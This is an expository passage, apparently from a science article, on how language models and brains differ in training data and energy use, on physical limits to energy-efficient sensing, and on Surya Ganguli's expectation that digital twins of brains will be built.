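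Language models and brains also differ greatly, however. Ganguli estimates that a language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about 100 million, which is 100,000 times fewer. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can take tens of megawatts. A theory that covered only what the two have in common would not explain these differences. Ganguli suspects that much of the difference in energy use arises because digital hardware uses energy to make every operation fast and reliable, while in biology individual steps can be unreliable as long as the final result is good enough.

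Irreducibility doesn't rule out a theory of the trade-off between energy and accuracy. Physicists have calculated the smallest error that a molecular sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. This limit applies to every sensor of the kind they analysed, whether or not anyone can predict its molecules step by step. Neurons have similar sensors, so the limit may also constrain how brains work. But it doesn't explain what a brain does with the signals it receives.

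Ganguli also expects researchers to build digital twins of brains, models accurate enough to experiment on and to use for controlling neural activity. He acknowledges that AI raises hard questions about the role of human understanding. A twin could let doctors predict a treatment's effect before any neuroscientist could explain it.
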